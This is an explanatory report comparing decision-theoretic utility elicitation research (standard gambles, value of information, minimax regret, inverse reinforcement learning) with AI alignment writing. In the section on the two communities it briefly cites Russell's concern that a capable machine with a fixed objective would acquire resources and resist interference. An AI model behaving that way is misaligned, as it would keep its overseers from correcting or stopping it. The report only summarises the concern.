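# Why AI alignment writing rarely cited decision-theoretic research on utility elicitation

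## Two research communities and one question: what does the person want?

Utility elicitation means asking a person questions to learn how much they value the possible outcomes of a decision, so that an adviser or a computer can choose well on their behalf. Decision analysts and AI researchers worked on it for decades. AI alignment research tries to build AI systems that do what people want, including systems far more capable than the people they serve. Around 2001, writers on alignment began to ask how a machine should act when nobody can tell it exactly what to aim for. Elicitation researchers had been working on a similar question, but alignment writers seldom cited them.

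Both groups would recognise the problem of booking a flight for someone else. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest ticket from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick a non-refundable ticket or an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out but did not think to mention. The forum post *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* recounts a milder example from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading academic voice on alignment, in which an assistant watches whether its owner prefers window or aisle seats and adjusts. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) turns flight booking into a game. A user and an assistant see three flights, and the assistant either guesses which one the user wants or asks for a description. Both players lose points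 for a wrong guess, but a right guess earns more if the assistant has not asked for a description, so it has to judge when it knows enough to guess.

### Utility and the standard gamble

A utility function is a numerical scale over outcomes such that a rational agent prefers the option with the higher expected value on it. That expected value is the option's expected utility. To compute it, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If Pr(s | d) is the probability that decision d leads to outcome s, and u(s) is the utility of that outcome, then

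EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) · u(s), summed over all outcomes s.

Suppose a ticket gives a 90% chance of arriving on time, with utility 0.8, and a 10% chance of a missed connection, with utility 0.2. Its expected utility is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, slightly higher than that of a slower flight with a guaranteed utility of 0.7.

This arithmetic is meaningful only if the numbers show how far apart the outcomes are for someone, as well as the order in which they rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles, each offering two equally likely prizes. The first gamble's prizes are numbered 2 and 4 and the second's are numbered 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

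Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure those distances by offering people lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If that person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are conventions, so the numbers can't be used to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

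This kind of question, called a standard gamble, asks whether a person prefers a sure outcome to a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Health researchers still use it. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns patients with a type of brain tumour, describes the conventional form. The respondent compares a state of illness with a gamble that restores perfect health with probability p and otherwise brings immediate death. The utility of the illness is the value of p at which the respondent is indifferent between the two.

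Utility elicitation is difficult because it takes so many questions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied prenatal tests for Down's syndrome, which raise the risk of miscarriage. A woman's best choice depends heavily on how she regards the risk of Down's syndrome and the risk of miscarriage. Their model had more than 70 realistic outcomes, and the usual procedure repeats a gamble at different odds for each one until the person's answer changes. People answer least reliably near the point of indifference, and the result depends on the sequence of odds the interviewer chooses. Clinicians had often settled for a single utility function for all patients, which led them to recommend the test to every woman over 35.

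So a machine will usually have to act on partial knowledge. Suppose a booking program thinks its traveller is equally likely to be short of money or short of time. A cheap flight with a long layover has utility 0.9 for a traveller short of money and 0.1 for one short of time; an expensive direct flight has utilities of 0.5 and 0.8. If the program must choose at once, it should buy the direct flight, which has an average utility of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the cheap one. If it can first ask which sort of traveller it has, it will buy the cheap flight for the one short of money and the direct flight for the one short of time, for an average of 0.85. The gain of 0.2 is the question's expected value of information, the average improvement in the decision from having the answer.

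Both communities have observed that a machine uncertain about a person's utilities can sometimes act on their average. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, derives this rule from the fact that expected utility is linear in the utilities. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes the complementary point that a machine may average away its uncertainty about the objective only if no further evidence about it can arrive.

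### Asking and observing

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people put into words, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. Ellis and Huang compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults, who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. An agent given only a subject's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, while an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. For about a quarter of the subjects, however, the instructions predicted the new choices better than the earlier choices did.

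This is modest evidence that people show what they want slightly better than they describe it, at least for small lotteries. It is weaker evidence for observing over asking, because the experimenters picked all 13 pairs. In utility elicitation terms, the subjects were answering questions when they chose, just as people do when they reply to a standard gamble. A machine that asks can pick the comparison that would help it most, though answering takes the person's time and patience. If it only observes, it has to learn from whatever choices the person happens to face, so it can't learn how much a traveller would value a direct flight if the traveller is never offered one.

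Some economists equate a preference with a disposition to choose, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, a person's behaviour is evidence of what they want, but it can be misleading.

### Acting step by step

Buying one ticket is a single decision. When decisions form a chain, with each action affecting what comes next, researchers use a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a utility to individual states or actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy achieves the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with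 later rewards discounted. *Going faster to see further*, for instance, applies MDPs to managing perishable stock.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see part of the state. In *Crying Baby*, a small teaching example, a carer can hear whether a baby cries but cannot see whether it is hungry. The carer can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it. The reward function subtracts 10 points for every step at which the baby is hungry, 5 for feeding and 0.5 for singing. If the carer ignores the baby, it cries 80% of the time when hungry and 10% of the time when not. A carer who starts with a 50% probability of hunger, ignores the baby and then hears crying should raise that probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. Researchers call this probability the carer's belief state, and the carer's policy has to be based on it.

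Singing doesn't feed the baby, but a fed baby never cries during a song, so crying then shows that the baby is hungry. Like asking a question, singing carries a small penalty and provides some information. The information isn't always worth the penalty. Over an unlimited period with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy never includes singing, though in some shorter versions it does.

The carer knows the reward function but is unsure about the baby's state. In Boutilier's model, the unseen state is the person's utility function. The system can ask the user standard gamble questions, each of which carries a penalty, or it can make a decision, which ends the process and gives the user that decision's expected utility. Questions change the system's beliefs about the utility function but not the function itself. Inverse reinforcement learning approaches the same unknown by inferring a reward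 function from observed behaviour.

The vocabulary for preferences is less settled than the mathematics. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists payoffs, values, goals, desires, utility function and reward function as names for an agent's preferences. "Value" is especially confusing because, as Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences*, it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, where machines learn from rewards, and a moral principle in discussions of alignment.

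### The two communities

The older community grew out of decision analysis, a profession that helps people and organisations make hard choices by modelling outcomes, probabilities and utilities. Its practitioners have their own society within INFORMS, an operations research association. By 2012, members of that society had met experts on artificial intelligence, climate change and national security at a workshop in Palo Alto (INFORMS, 2012).

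AI researchers who built software for decision support took up the same problems. They published at the annual conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and at the general AI conference AAAI, where the papers by Chajewska and colleagues and by Boutilier appeared. According to Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, UAI's founders met in 1985 because they felt that the rest of AI was not giving probability fair consideration; the prevailing opinion was that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data. The conference has taken place every year since, according to AUAI, the association that runs it.

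These researchers tended to work on bounded, practical choices. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009), a set of lecture slides, reports tests on car rental and apartment search. It also describes a "preference bottleneck" in AI, meaning that the user's preferences are often unknown and vary much more widely than the workings of the world in which the decision is made. The community's problem was how a system should choose its questions to a person with limited patience, and when it should stop asking and recommend something.

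The second community started largely outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about "Friendly AI", AI that would still benefit people after it became more intelligent than them. They and others who joined the discussion published on forums such as LessWrong, in institute reports and in edited volumes. "Alignment" later became the usual name for the subject, and academics such as Russell brought it into conference papers and university research.

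Russell worries that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to acquire resources and resist interference to achieve it. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The second community's problem was how to build a machine, perhaps far more capable than its makers, that reliably acts on what people want even though nobody can write that down in full.

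Both communities start from expected utility theory. LessWrong's *expected utility* entry gives the textbook definition and credits von Neumann and Morgenstern. But the two communities study very different settings. Boutilier's system picks from a fixed set of options with known effects, and its work ends once it has picked one. The machines that worried the alignment writers would act in the open world and might interfere with the people whose preferences they were supposed to serve.

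### Three claims to keep apart

Reference lists show whether alignment writers cited elicitation research. Russell's chapter is one example of the omission. Russell calls uncertainty about objectives "a relatively unstudied concept in AI" and gives medical treatment as a problem where researchers mostly overlooked it in the 1980s. Chajewska and colleagues had already treated the objectives in a medical decision as uncertain in 2000, but the chapter cites neither their paper nor any other on utility elicitation. However, this is one short chapter for general readers, so it proves little about a whole literature.

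A missing reference does not show whether the alignment writers knew the research, because writers leave out work they know for many reasons, such as lack of space or apparent irrelevance. Russell wrote a paper on POMDPs in 1995 with Ronald Parr, who later co-authored the prenatal testing study. This connection makes it plausible that Russell knew of the later work, but does not show that he did.

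The third claim, that alignment writers would have gained from the research, could be false even if the first two were true. A method that needs a list of 70 outcomes and a patient willing to discuss them may not help someone worried about a machine that can act anywhere. The claim could also be true of writers who knew the research well but failed to see how it applied. Testing it requires finding particular elicitation results that would have saved the alignment writers work or changed their conclusions. The report tests each of the three claims separately.

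## Choosing which questions to ask, 1976 to 2008

When alignment writers took up the subject around 2001, elicitation researchers already had a standard procedure for measuring a person's utilities in full and a new method that required much less measurement. The standard procedure comes from decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Chajewska, Koller, Boutilier and their co-authors all cite it.

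Keeney and Raiffa dealt with outcomes that differ in several respects, or attributes. A holiday, for instance, has a price, a climate and a standard of hotel. If a change in one attribute is worth the same to a person whatever the levels of the others, that person's utility function is additive. For an outcome x with attributes x₁ to xₙ,

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each v scores one attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and each λ is the weight of that attribute. An analyst can find each v with standard gambles about that attribute alone, then ask a second round of questions to fix the weights. Ten attributes with five levels each make almost ten million outcomes, but an additive function needs only 50 scores and ten weights.

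Chajewska and Koller wrote in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000) that this procedure became a gold standard in many applications. But people's utilities were seldom additive. Researchers who searched databases of elicited utilities rarely found additive patterns, so interviewers usually went back to asking about every outcome. Interviewers got through about ten outcomes an hour, so a full assessment for prenatal testing would have taken more than six hours, even after Chajewska and Koller had cut the list to 66 outcomes. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions.

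### The value of a question

Chajewska and colleagues designed a program that can recommend a strategy without finding a patient's whole utility function. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions a new patient might have. It finds the best strategy under that distribution and checks whether the strategy is good enough to recommend. If not, it chooses a question to ask the patient, updates the distribution based on her answer and repeats the process.

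The prior comes from other people's utility functions, which medical centres were already collecting for cost-benefit studies of treatments. Chajewska and Koller showed how to learn a distribution from these records. They assumed that a population contains several types of people, and that within each type utilities follow a bell curve around an average. Their algorithm infers the types and the averages together, although the records don't include each person's type. They applied it to interviews with 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco, each of whom had assessed 22 outcomes. Models with several types fitted these data better than models with one. If a new patient's answers fit none of the types, the interviewer could ask extra questions to rule out a mistake.

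The program uses the prior to compute the average utility of each outcome and acts on those averages, as the flight-booking program did. Each possible utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so averaging them makes sense only if they are put on a common scale. Boutilier acknowledged this problem in a footnote and invited uneasy readers to think of the utilities as sums of money.

To choose a question, the program computes the expected value of information, an idea that Ronald Howard had set out in 1966. Let V be the expected utility of the best decision on present knowledge, and let V(yes) and V(no) be the same quantity after each possible answer. The value of the question is then

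EVOI = Pr(yes) · V(yes) + Pr(no) · V(no) − V.

In a simple example, a program must choose between two options for a user. Option A is worth 0.6 to the user for certain. Option B is worth u, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the program can't ask a question, it should choose A, because B is worth only 0.5 on average. If it can ask one, it could ask whether u is above 0.6. In standard gamble form, it would ask whether the user prefers B to a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The user says yes with probability 0.4, and the program switches to B, which is then worth 0.8 on average. Otherwise it keeps A. The expected value is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so asking raises it by 0.08.

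Asking whether u is above 0.5 would halve the uncertainty about u but improve the decision slightly less. A yes leads to B, worth 0.75 on average, and a no leads to A, worth 0.6, for an expected value of 0.675 and a gain of 0.075. The gain is smaller because a user who says yes may value B at, say, 0.55, and would have been better off with A.

Chajewska and colleagues proved a general version of this. A threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions, but the best threshold always lies where two strategies tie, as A and B do at 0.6. They also showed that the number of strategies worth comparing for each outcome is no larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree. Together these results reduce the search to a manageable list. The proof assumes that a patient's utilities for different outcomes are independent, and the researchers used approximations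 where they are not. Their program moves to whichever outcome now matters most to the decision, whereas a conventional interview stays with one outcome until it finds the point of indifference.

The program stops when the expected utility loss of its recommendation falls below a threshold chosen in advance. If d is the recommended strategy and d*(u) is the best strategy for a patient with utility function u, then

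expected loss = E[ EU(d*(u), u) − EU(d, u) ],

where the average runs over all the utility functions that the patient may still have. The program estimates it by drawing utility functions at random from its current distribution and finding the best strategy for each. In the example, recommending A straight away has an expected loss of 0.08. A program that tolerates a loss of 0.1 would ask nothing, while one that tolerates only 0.02 would ask about B first.

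The researchers tested the program on one fifth of the 51 women's records at a time, using the other four fifths to estimate the prior. They repeated the test for every possible age of the mother, because age changes the probability of Down's syndrome. Depending on age, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two stopping thresholds, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the tighter one, an expected loss of 0.02. It never asked more than 16. The questions were also fairly easy to answer, because the thresholds in the first 20 were on average 0.21 away from the woman's own point of indifference.

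These numbers are very small compared with a six-hour interview. The average loss was also small. On a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst outcomes, it was 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser threshold and 0.001 to 0.015 with the tighter one. But a few women would have fared much worse, with losses as high as 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the tighter one. The test also used recorded utilities instead of live patients, so it could not show how well the method works when a patient is tired or has misunderstood the question.

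### Looking more than one question ahead

Chajewska and colleagues computed the expected value of information as if the program would decide immediately after the next answer. They knew this was a simplification, but considered it intractable to account for every possible sequence of later questions. Boutilier showed in 2002 that the simplification can leave a program with no reason to ask anything.

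In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at 0.9 to 1 each and the other four at 0 to 0.1. The program is not told which pair the user prefers, and all six pairs are equally likely. It can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or it can choose a safe seventh outcome worth 0.7 to 0.8.

The safe outcome is worth 0.75 on average, and a pair chosen blindly only 0.35. Suppose the program asks about outcome 6 and the user says they like it. The favourite pair must then be either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. If the program picks one of these, it is equally likely to be right, which is worth 0.95, or half right, which is worth 0.5. The average is 0.725, still less than the safe outcome. No other single answer changes the decision either, so every question has an expected value of zero, and a program that looks one step ahead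 takes the safe outcome. A second question would have identified the pair and raised the expected utility to 0.95. Each question reduces utility by only 0.02 in this example, so asking two is clearly worthwhile.

A POMDP avoids the problem because it values a question by everything that may follow. Let P be the program's current distribution over utility functions, and P_r the distribution after it has heard response r. The value of being in state P is the larger of two quantities:

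- the expected utility of the best decision the program could make now, max EU(d, P);
- the value of the best question, max [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r) ], where c(q) is the cost of question q, the sum covers its possible responses, and γ is a discount factor.

The V on the second line is the same value function, applied to the state after the response, so it already includes the benefit of further questions. Under this formula, the program makes its decision as soon as no further question is worth asking. Boutilier's simulated users gave the wrong answer 3% of the time, so the program treated each answer as evidence rather than fact. On the ring, a program trained this way asked two or three questions and then chose the right pair.

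Solving the equations is difficult because both the possible utility functions and the possible thresholds form a continuum. Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, training took over three hours on a computer of the time, after which the program could choose a question in a few hundredths of a second. In preliminary results, the program usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones because the approximation was crude. Boutilier left a systematic comparison with the one-step method to a longer version of the paper. In the ring example, looking one step ahead fails, but the example was designed to produce that failure, and the one-step method had worked well on the prenatal data.

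Boutilier also proposed extensions that would bring the model closer to alignment writers' concerns. One allowed for utility functions that change over time, which Chajewska and colleagues had also suggested. Another was a system that pursues its own goal, such as profit, and learns about users' preferences to predict what they will buy. Users would then have a reason to hide their preferences, and Boutilier suggested treating the interaction as a game.

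### Deciding without a prior

Both methods need a prior, and for many decisions nobody has a database of other people's utilities. Older work in decision analysis did not need a prior. In 1984 Chelsea White, Andrew Sage and Shigeru Dozono treated each answer as a constraint that rules out some utility functions, so the analyst could discard options that cannot be best. But this approach often leaves several options, with no rule for choosing among them.

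Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, supplied such a rule. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the user's answers so far. The regret of decision d under a utility function u is the amount the user loses by not having the best decision:

R(d, u) = max EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u), with the maximum taken over all decisions d′.

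The maximum regret of d is the largest value of R(d, u) over all u in U, as though an adversary picked the user's utility function after the program chose d. The program recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret. That regret, called the minimax regret, is an upper bound on the loss, whatever the user's true utilities are.

If the program chooses A, its maximum regret is 0.4, reached if B is worth 1. If it chooses B, its maximum regret is 0.6, reached if B is worth 0. So it chooses A, as it did under expected utility. If it first asks whether u is above 0.6, either answer brings the regret to zero, because the program then knows which option is at least as good as the other. If it instead asks whether u is above 0.5, a yes leaves a possible regret of 0.1.

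Maximising expected utility and minimising maximum regret can lead to different choices. Suppose that everyone values A at 0.6, while nine people in ten value B at 0.7 and the tenth values it at 0. A program that maximises expected utility would choose B, which is worth 0.63 on average. A program that minimises maximum regret would choose A, however rare the tenth person is, because the user could lose at most 0.1 by getting A instead of B, but 0.6 by getting B instead of A.

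Critics have long considered the criterion too cautious for this reason. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) discuss the objections. One is that adding a third option can change the rule's choice between the first two, even if the rule would not choose the third. Another is that a decision maker who doesn't know the probabilities can always estimate them. The researchers reply that priors over utility functions are hard to construct and compute with, whereas upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain. They add that a recommendation that is good on average does little for someone for whom it turns out badly. Clients who used automated elicitation for procurement had complained about this because they wanted a guarantee that they were not missing large savings.

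The case for regret is strongest when the program can keep asking questions, since a cautious choice matters less if a few answers can shrink the worst case. But the program then needs a good rule for choosing questions, and Wang and Boutilier found that the obvious rules fail. Adding an option C to the example shows why. Its value, like B's, may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the program knows of no relation between the two values. A still has the smallest maximum regret, 0.4.

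A cautious program might judge each question by its less helpful answer and choose the one that still reduces regret most. With three options, no question reduces regret if the less helpful answer comes back. If the user says that B is worth little, C might still be worth 1, and the regret stays at 0.4. The program therefore stops without asking anything.

Another rule averages the improvements from the two possible answers, regardless of how likely each answer is. The most helpful answer would be that B is as good as the best possible outcome, so the program asks whether it is. The user will almost certainly say no, which gives the program no new information, so it asks the same question again.

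Wang and Boutilier's preferred rule weights each answer by its probability, and in the simplest version treats all remaining utility values as equally likely. In the example, it leads the program to ask whether B is worth more than 0.8. A yes has a 20% chance and would let the program choose B with a maximum regret of only 0.2. They proved that under this rule, some question always has a positive expected improvement until regret reaches zero. The rule brings back a prior, but only for choosing questions. If the prior is wrong, the program may ask more questions than necessary, but the guarantee on its recommendation still holds.

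They compared the rules on simulated users bidding for three goods in separate auctions. With the preferred rule, the average guaranteed loss fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual loss was close to zero by then. The plain average still left a guaranteed loss of 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than choosing questions at random. The cautious rule stopped after at most five questions, with an average guaranteed loss of 0.8.

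In another test, a program chose among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco for simulated users who cared about price, delays, missed connections, the journey to the hotel and the risk of losing their room. When the users had similar tastes and the program had a rough description of them, it found the best flight within four questions in every run. Researchers later extended minimax regret to Markov decision processes with unknown reward functions.

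### Utilities built from parts

A catalogue of 20 flights is small compared with the car-rental problem that Boutilier and colleagues studied. That problem had 26 attributes, including the car's size, maker and safety features, which made about 62 billion combinations. No program can store a separate utility for each combination, but an additive function would be too simple because attributes interact. In their model of house buying, a pool requires a large yard and a fence, and a nearby park can make up for a small yard.

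They used a compromise that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had described in 1967. A factored utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few attributes:

u(x) = f₁(x[1]) + f₂(x[2]) + … + f_K(x[K]),

where x[k] stands for the attributes that matter to the k-th function, or factor. The same attribute may appear in several factors, so a fence can interact with both the yard and the pool. The house model had almost 48 million possible houses but needed only 160 numbers.

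The customer in these problems gets the chosen car or house for certain, so a complete ranking would be enough to find the best one. Boutilier and colleagues still wanted numerical utilities, because a program that stops asking questions early needs a measure of how much worse its recommendation might be than the best option, and a ranking doesn't provide one.

Factoring also made regret practical to compute. The program picks the option with the least regret against a short list of rivals. It then searches for the rival and utility function that would make this choice look worst, adds them to the list, and repeats until it can find nothing worse. For the car-rental problem, this took 63 additions and 15 seconds.

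Their simplest rule for choosing questions was to take the number with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds and ask about the midpoint. If n numbers are unknown and the largest gaps in each factor add up to m, then n · log₂(m/ε) questions always bring the minimax regret down to ε. This guarantee is weak, because cutting the bound for the house model to a tenth could take up to about 530 questions. Many of these would be wasted, since they may concern combinations that nobody sells.

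Under a second rule, the current solution strategy, the program asks only about numbers that affect the option it would now recommend or the alternative that could beat it by the most. With simulated customers, this reduced the maximum possible loss in the car-rental problem from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% after 80 questions. For houses, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120. Limiting computation to five seconds per question made no noticeable difference. The researchers conceded that 160 questions, the number needed to bring the maximum possible loss almost to zero for car rental, might be too many for an ordinary purchase, but they thought it reasonable when the stakes were high.

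The theory behind these questions had a gap. Suppose one factor covers the yard and the fence, and another covers the fence and the pool. Adding 5 points for a fence to the first factor and subtracting 5 points for a fence from the second leaves every house's total unchanged. The value of "a large yard with a fence" on its own is therefore arbitrary, and a question about it has no definite answer.

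Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, solved this by choosing a reference outcome, such as the customer's present car. When the program asks about one factor, it fixes the attributes that interact with that factor at their reference levels. It might ask whether the customer prefers one combination of the factor's attributes to another, or to a lottery between the factor's best and worst combinations. Such questions involve few attributes, which matters because people struggle to weigh more than five or six at once. To put all the factors on one scale, the program also needs the utilities of two complete outcomes for each factor.

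Braziunas and Boutilier tried several mixtures of questions on a car-rental problem of the same size and on a database of 186 apartments. For car rental, almost every mixture reduced the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The exception, which used only comparisons between partial outcomes, still worked well for about the first ten questions. Only the mixtures that included questions about complete outcomes reduced regret to zero. The program took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer, which is fast enough for a live conversation. The customers were again simulated, and Braziunas and Boutilier left for later work any experiments with real people, whose answers can depend on the wording and order of the questions.

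## Asking for rewards and inferring them, 1998 to 2014

The programs described so far ended by recommending a single option, such as a car or a house. A machine that acts step by step needs a reward function covering every state it might pass through, which people find even harder to supply. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a person riding a bicycle is optimising. Cyclists trade off speed, effort and the risk of falling, but few could say exactly how much of one they would accept for a given change in another.

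Between 1998 and 2014, some AI researchers developed ways to infer an unknown reward function from what people did, and others developed ways to ask people about it.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Russell defined the first problem in a 1998 conference paper, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) quotes his definition. A machine receives a record of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, a record of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment. It must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Control theorists had worked on a similar problem for decades. Rudolf Kalman posed the "inverse optimal control" problem in 1964 and solved a simple case, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024).

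In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first version for Markov decision processes, asking which reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. The actions are numbered so that the agent takes action 1 in every state, and rewards are assumed to depend only on the state. P₁ is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action 1, and Pₐ is the same table for another action a. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP₁V. This rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

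Action 1 is optimal if the agent could never do better by switching to another action for one step. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this condition amounts to P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives the constraint on rewards:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

Suppose someone can spend each day in a café or a library, and always goes to the library. The constraint then reduces to R(library) ≥ R(café). If the café is worth 0, the library could be worth 1 or 100. It could also be worth 0, because every action is optimal when all rewards are equal. The behaviour shows that the library is worth at least as much as the café, but not how much more, which is what standard gambles were designed to measure.

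Behaviour can reveal how far apart a person's options are in value if one of them happens to be a gamble. Suppose the person could also set out for a museum, which is worth 1 to them but is closed 40% of the time, in which case they end up in the café, worth 0. The trip to the museum is worth 0.6 on average, so if they still choose the library, it must be worth at least 0.6. An interviewer could have asked about this choice directly and then asked again with different odds, whereas an observer has to wait for the odds to change.

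According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell noticed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. One rule favours rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best action by as much as possible. This excludes the useless answer that everything is worth the same, but it rests on a convention rather than on evidence about the person.

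Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 to keep all the candidates and give each a probability. They start with a prior over reward functions and treat each observed action as evidence. They also drop the assumption that the agent always acts optimally. If Q(s, a, R) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, given reward function R, then the probability that the agent chooses a is

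Pr(a | s, R) = exp(α · Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α · Q(s, b, R)), summed over all available actions b.

The number α represents confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. If going to the library is worth 0.5 more than going to the café, an agent with α = 2 chooses the library 73% of the time, and one with α = 10 does so more than 99% of the time. The machine updates the prior by multiplying the probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed actions under that function, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

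Mistakes are informative under this formula because people make fewer of them when more is at stake. But the formula contains only the product of α and the difference in value. An agent with α = 1 and a difference of 1 would also choose the library 73% of the time, so an observer can't tell a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one. Ramachandran and Amir treat α as a given parameter.

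The prior can reflect what is known about the task. For example, if most states probably don't matter, it can concentrate on rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to using one such prior and keeping only the most probable reward function, provided the agent's policy is optimal and fully known. For adventure games, they used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. For instance, whether a door is locked matters little once the player has the treasure.

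They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated agent. One had almost learned the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies it produced lost less value. Because the agents were simulated, the tests don't show whether human mistakes follow the formula.

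### Asking about rewards

Elicitation researchers mostly studied single decisions. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) still describes preference elicitation as typically covering single-step problems and inverse reinforcement learning as covering sequences. But some elicitation researchers did study sequences. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier extended the minimax regret approach to rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

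They gave three reasons why people find rewards hard to state. The first, familiar from decision analysis, is that people struggle to put numbers on the strength of their preferences. The second is that an MDP needs a number for every combination of state and action. The third, which arises only in sequential decisions, is that people confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value. A traveller may place a high value on reaching the departure gate on time, although this is good only because it leads to the flight. If the traveller gives the gate a high reward of its own, a machine may count the benefit twice.

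In Regan and Boutilier's program, the user only has to answer yes or no to bound queries of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" The program can rephrase each query as a standard gamble. Each answer raises the lower bound on that reward or lowers the upper bound.

To compare policies, the program uses visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is then r · f, the sum of each reward multiplied by its frequency. If R is the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, the maximum regret of a policy with frequencies f is

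MR(f, R) = max [ r · g − r · f ], where the maximum is over all reward functions r in R and all rival policies g.

The program recommends the policy with the smallest maximum regret. To calculate that regret, it assumes an adversary who chooses one reward function for the whole sequence of decisions. Planning backwards one step at a time would be faster, but it would let the adversary change the rewards at every step and so overstate the maximum regret.

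The program also uses visitation frequencies to choose its questions. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where a policy stays forever has a frequency of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while a state it visits only at the start has a frequency of 1. An uncertainty of 0.2 about the reward could therefore change the policy's value by 2 in the first case but only by 0.2 in the second. The program multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by its frequency, under either the recommended policy or the rival policy that could beat it by the most, and asks about the midpoint of the gap with the largest product. This adapts the current solution strategy from the car-rental work.

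Regan and Boutilier tried it on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The program found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 queries on average, and a provably optimal one in fewer than 100. Most rewards were still poorly known at the end, when the combined width of the gaps was 67.8% of the original. A simpler strategy of always querying the widest gap cut this figure to 15.6% but took longer to reduce regret.

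They also compared minimax regret with maximin, the criterion that most earlier work on uncertain MDPs had used. A maximin program chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, even if another policy would do better in the chosen policy's worst case. The regret-based program asked more useful questions, so it soon overtook the maximin programs even on the guaranteed value of its policies.

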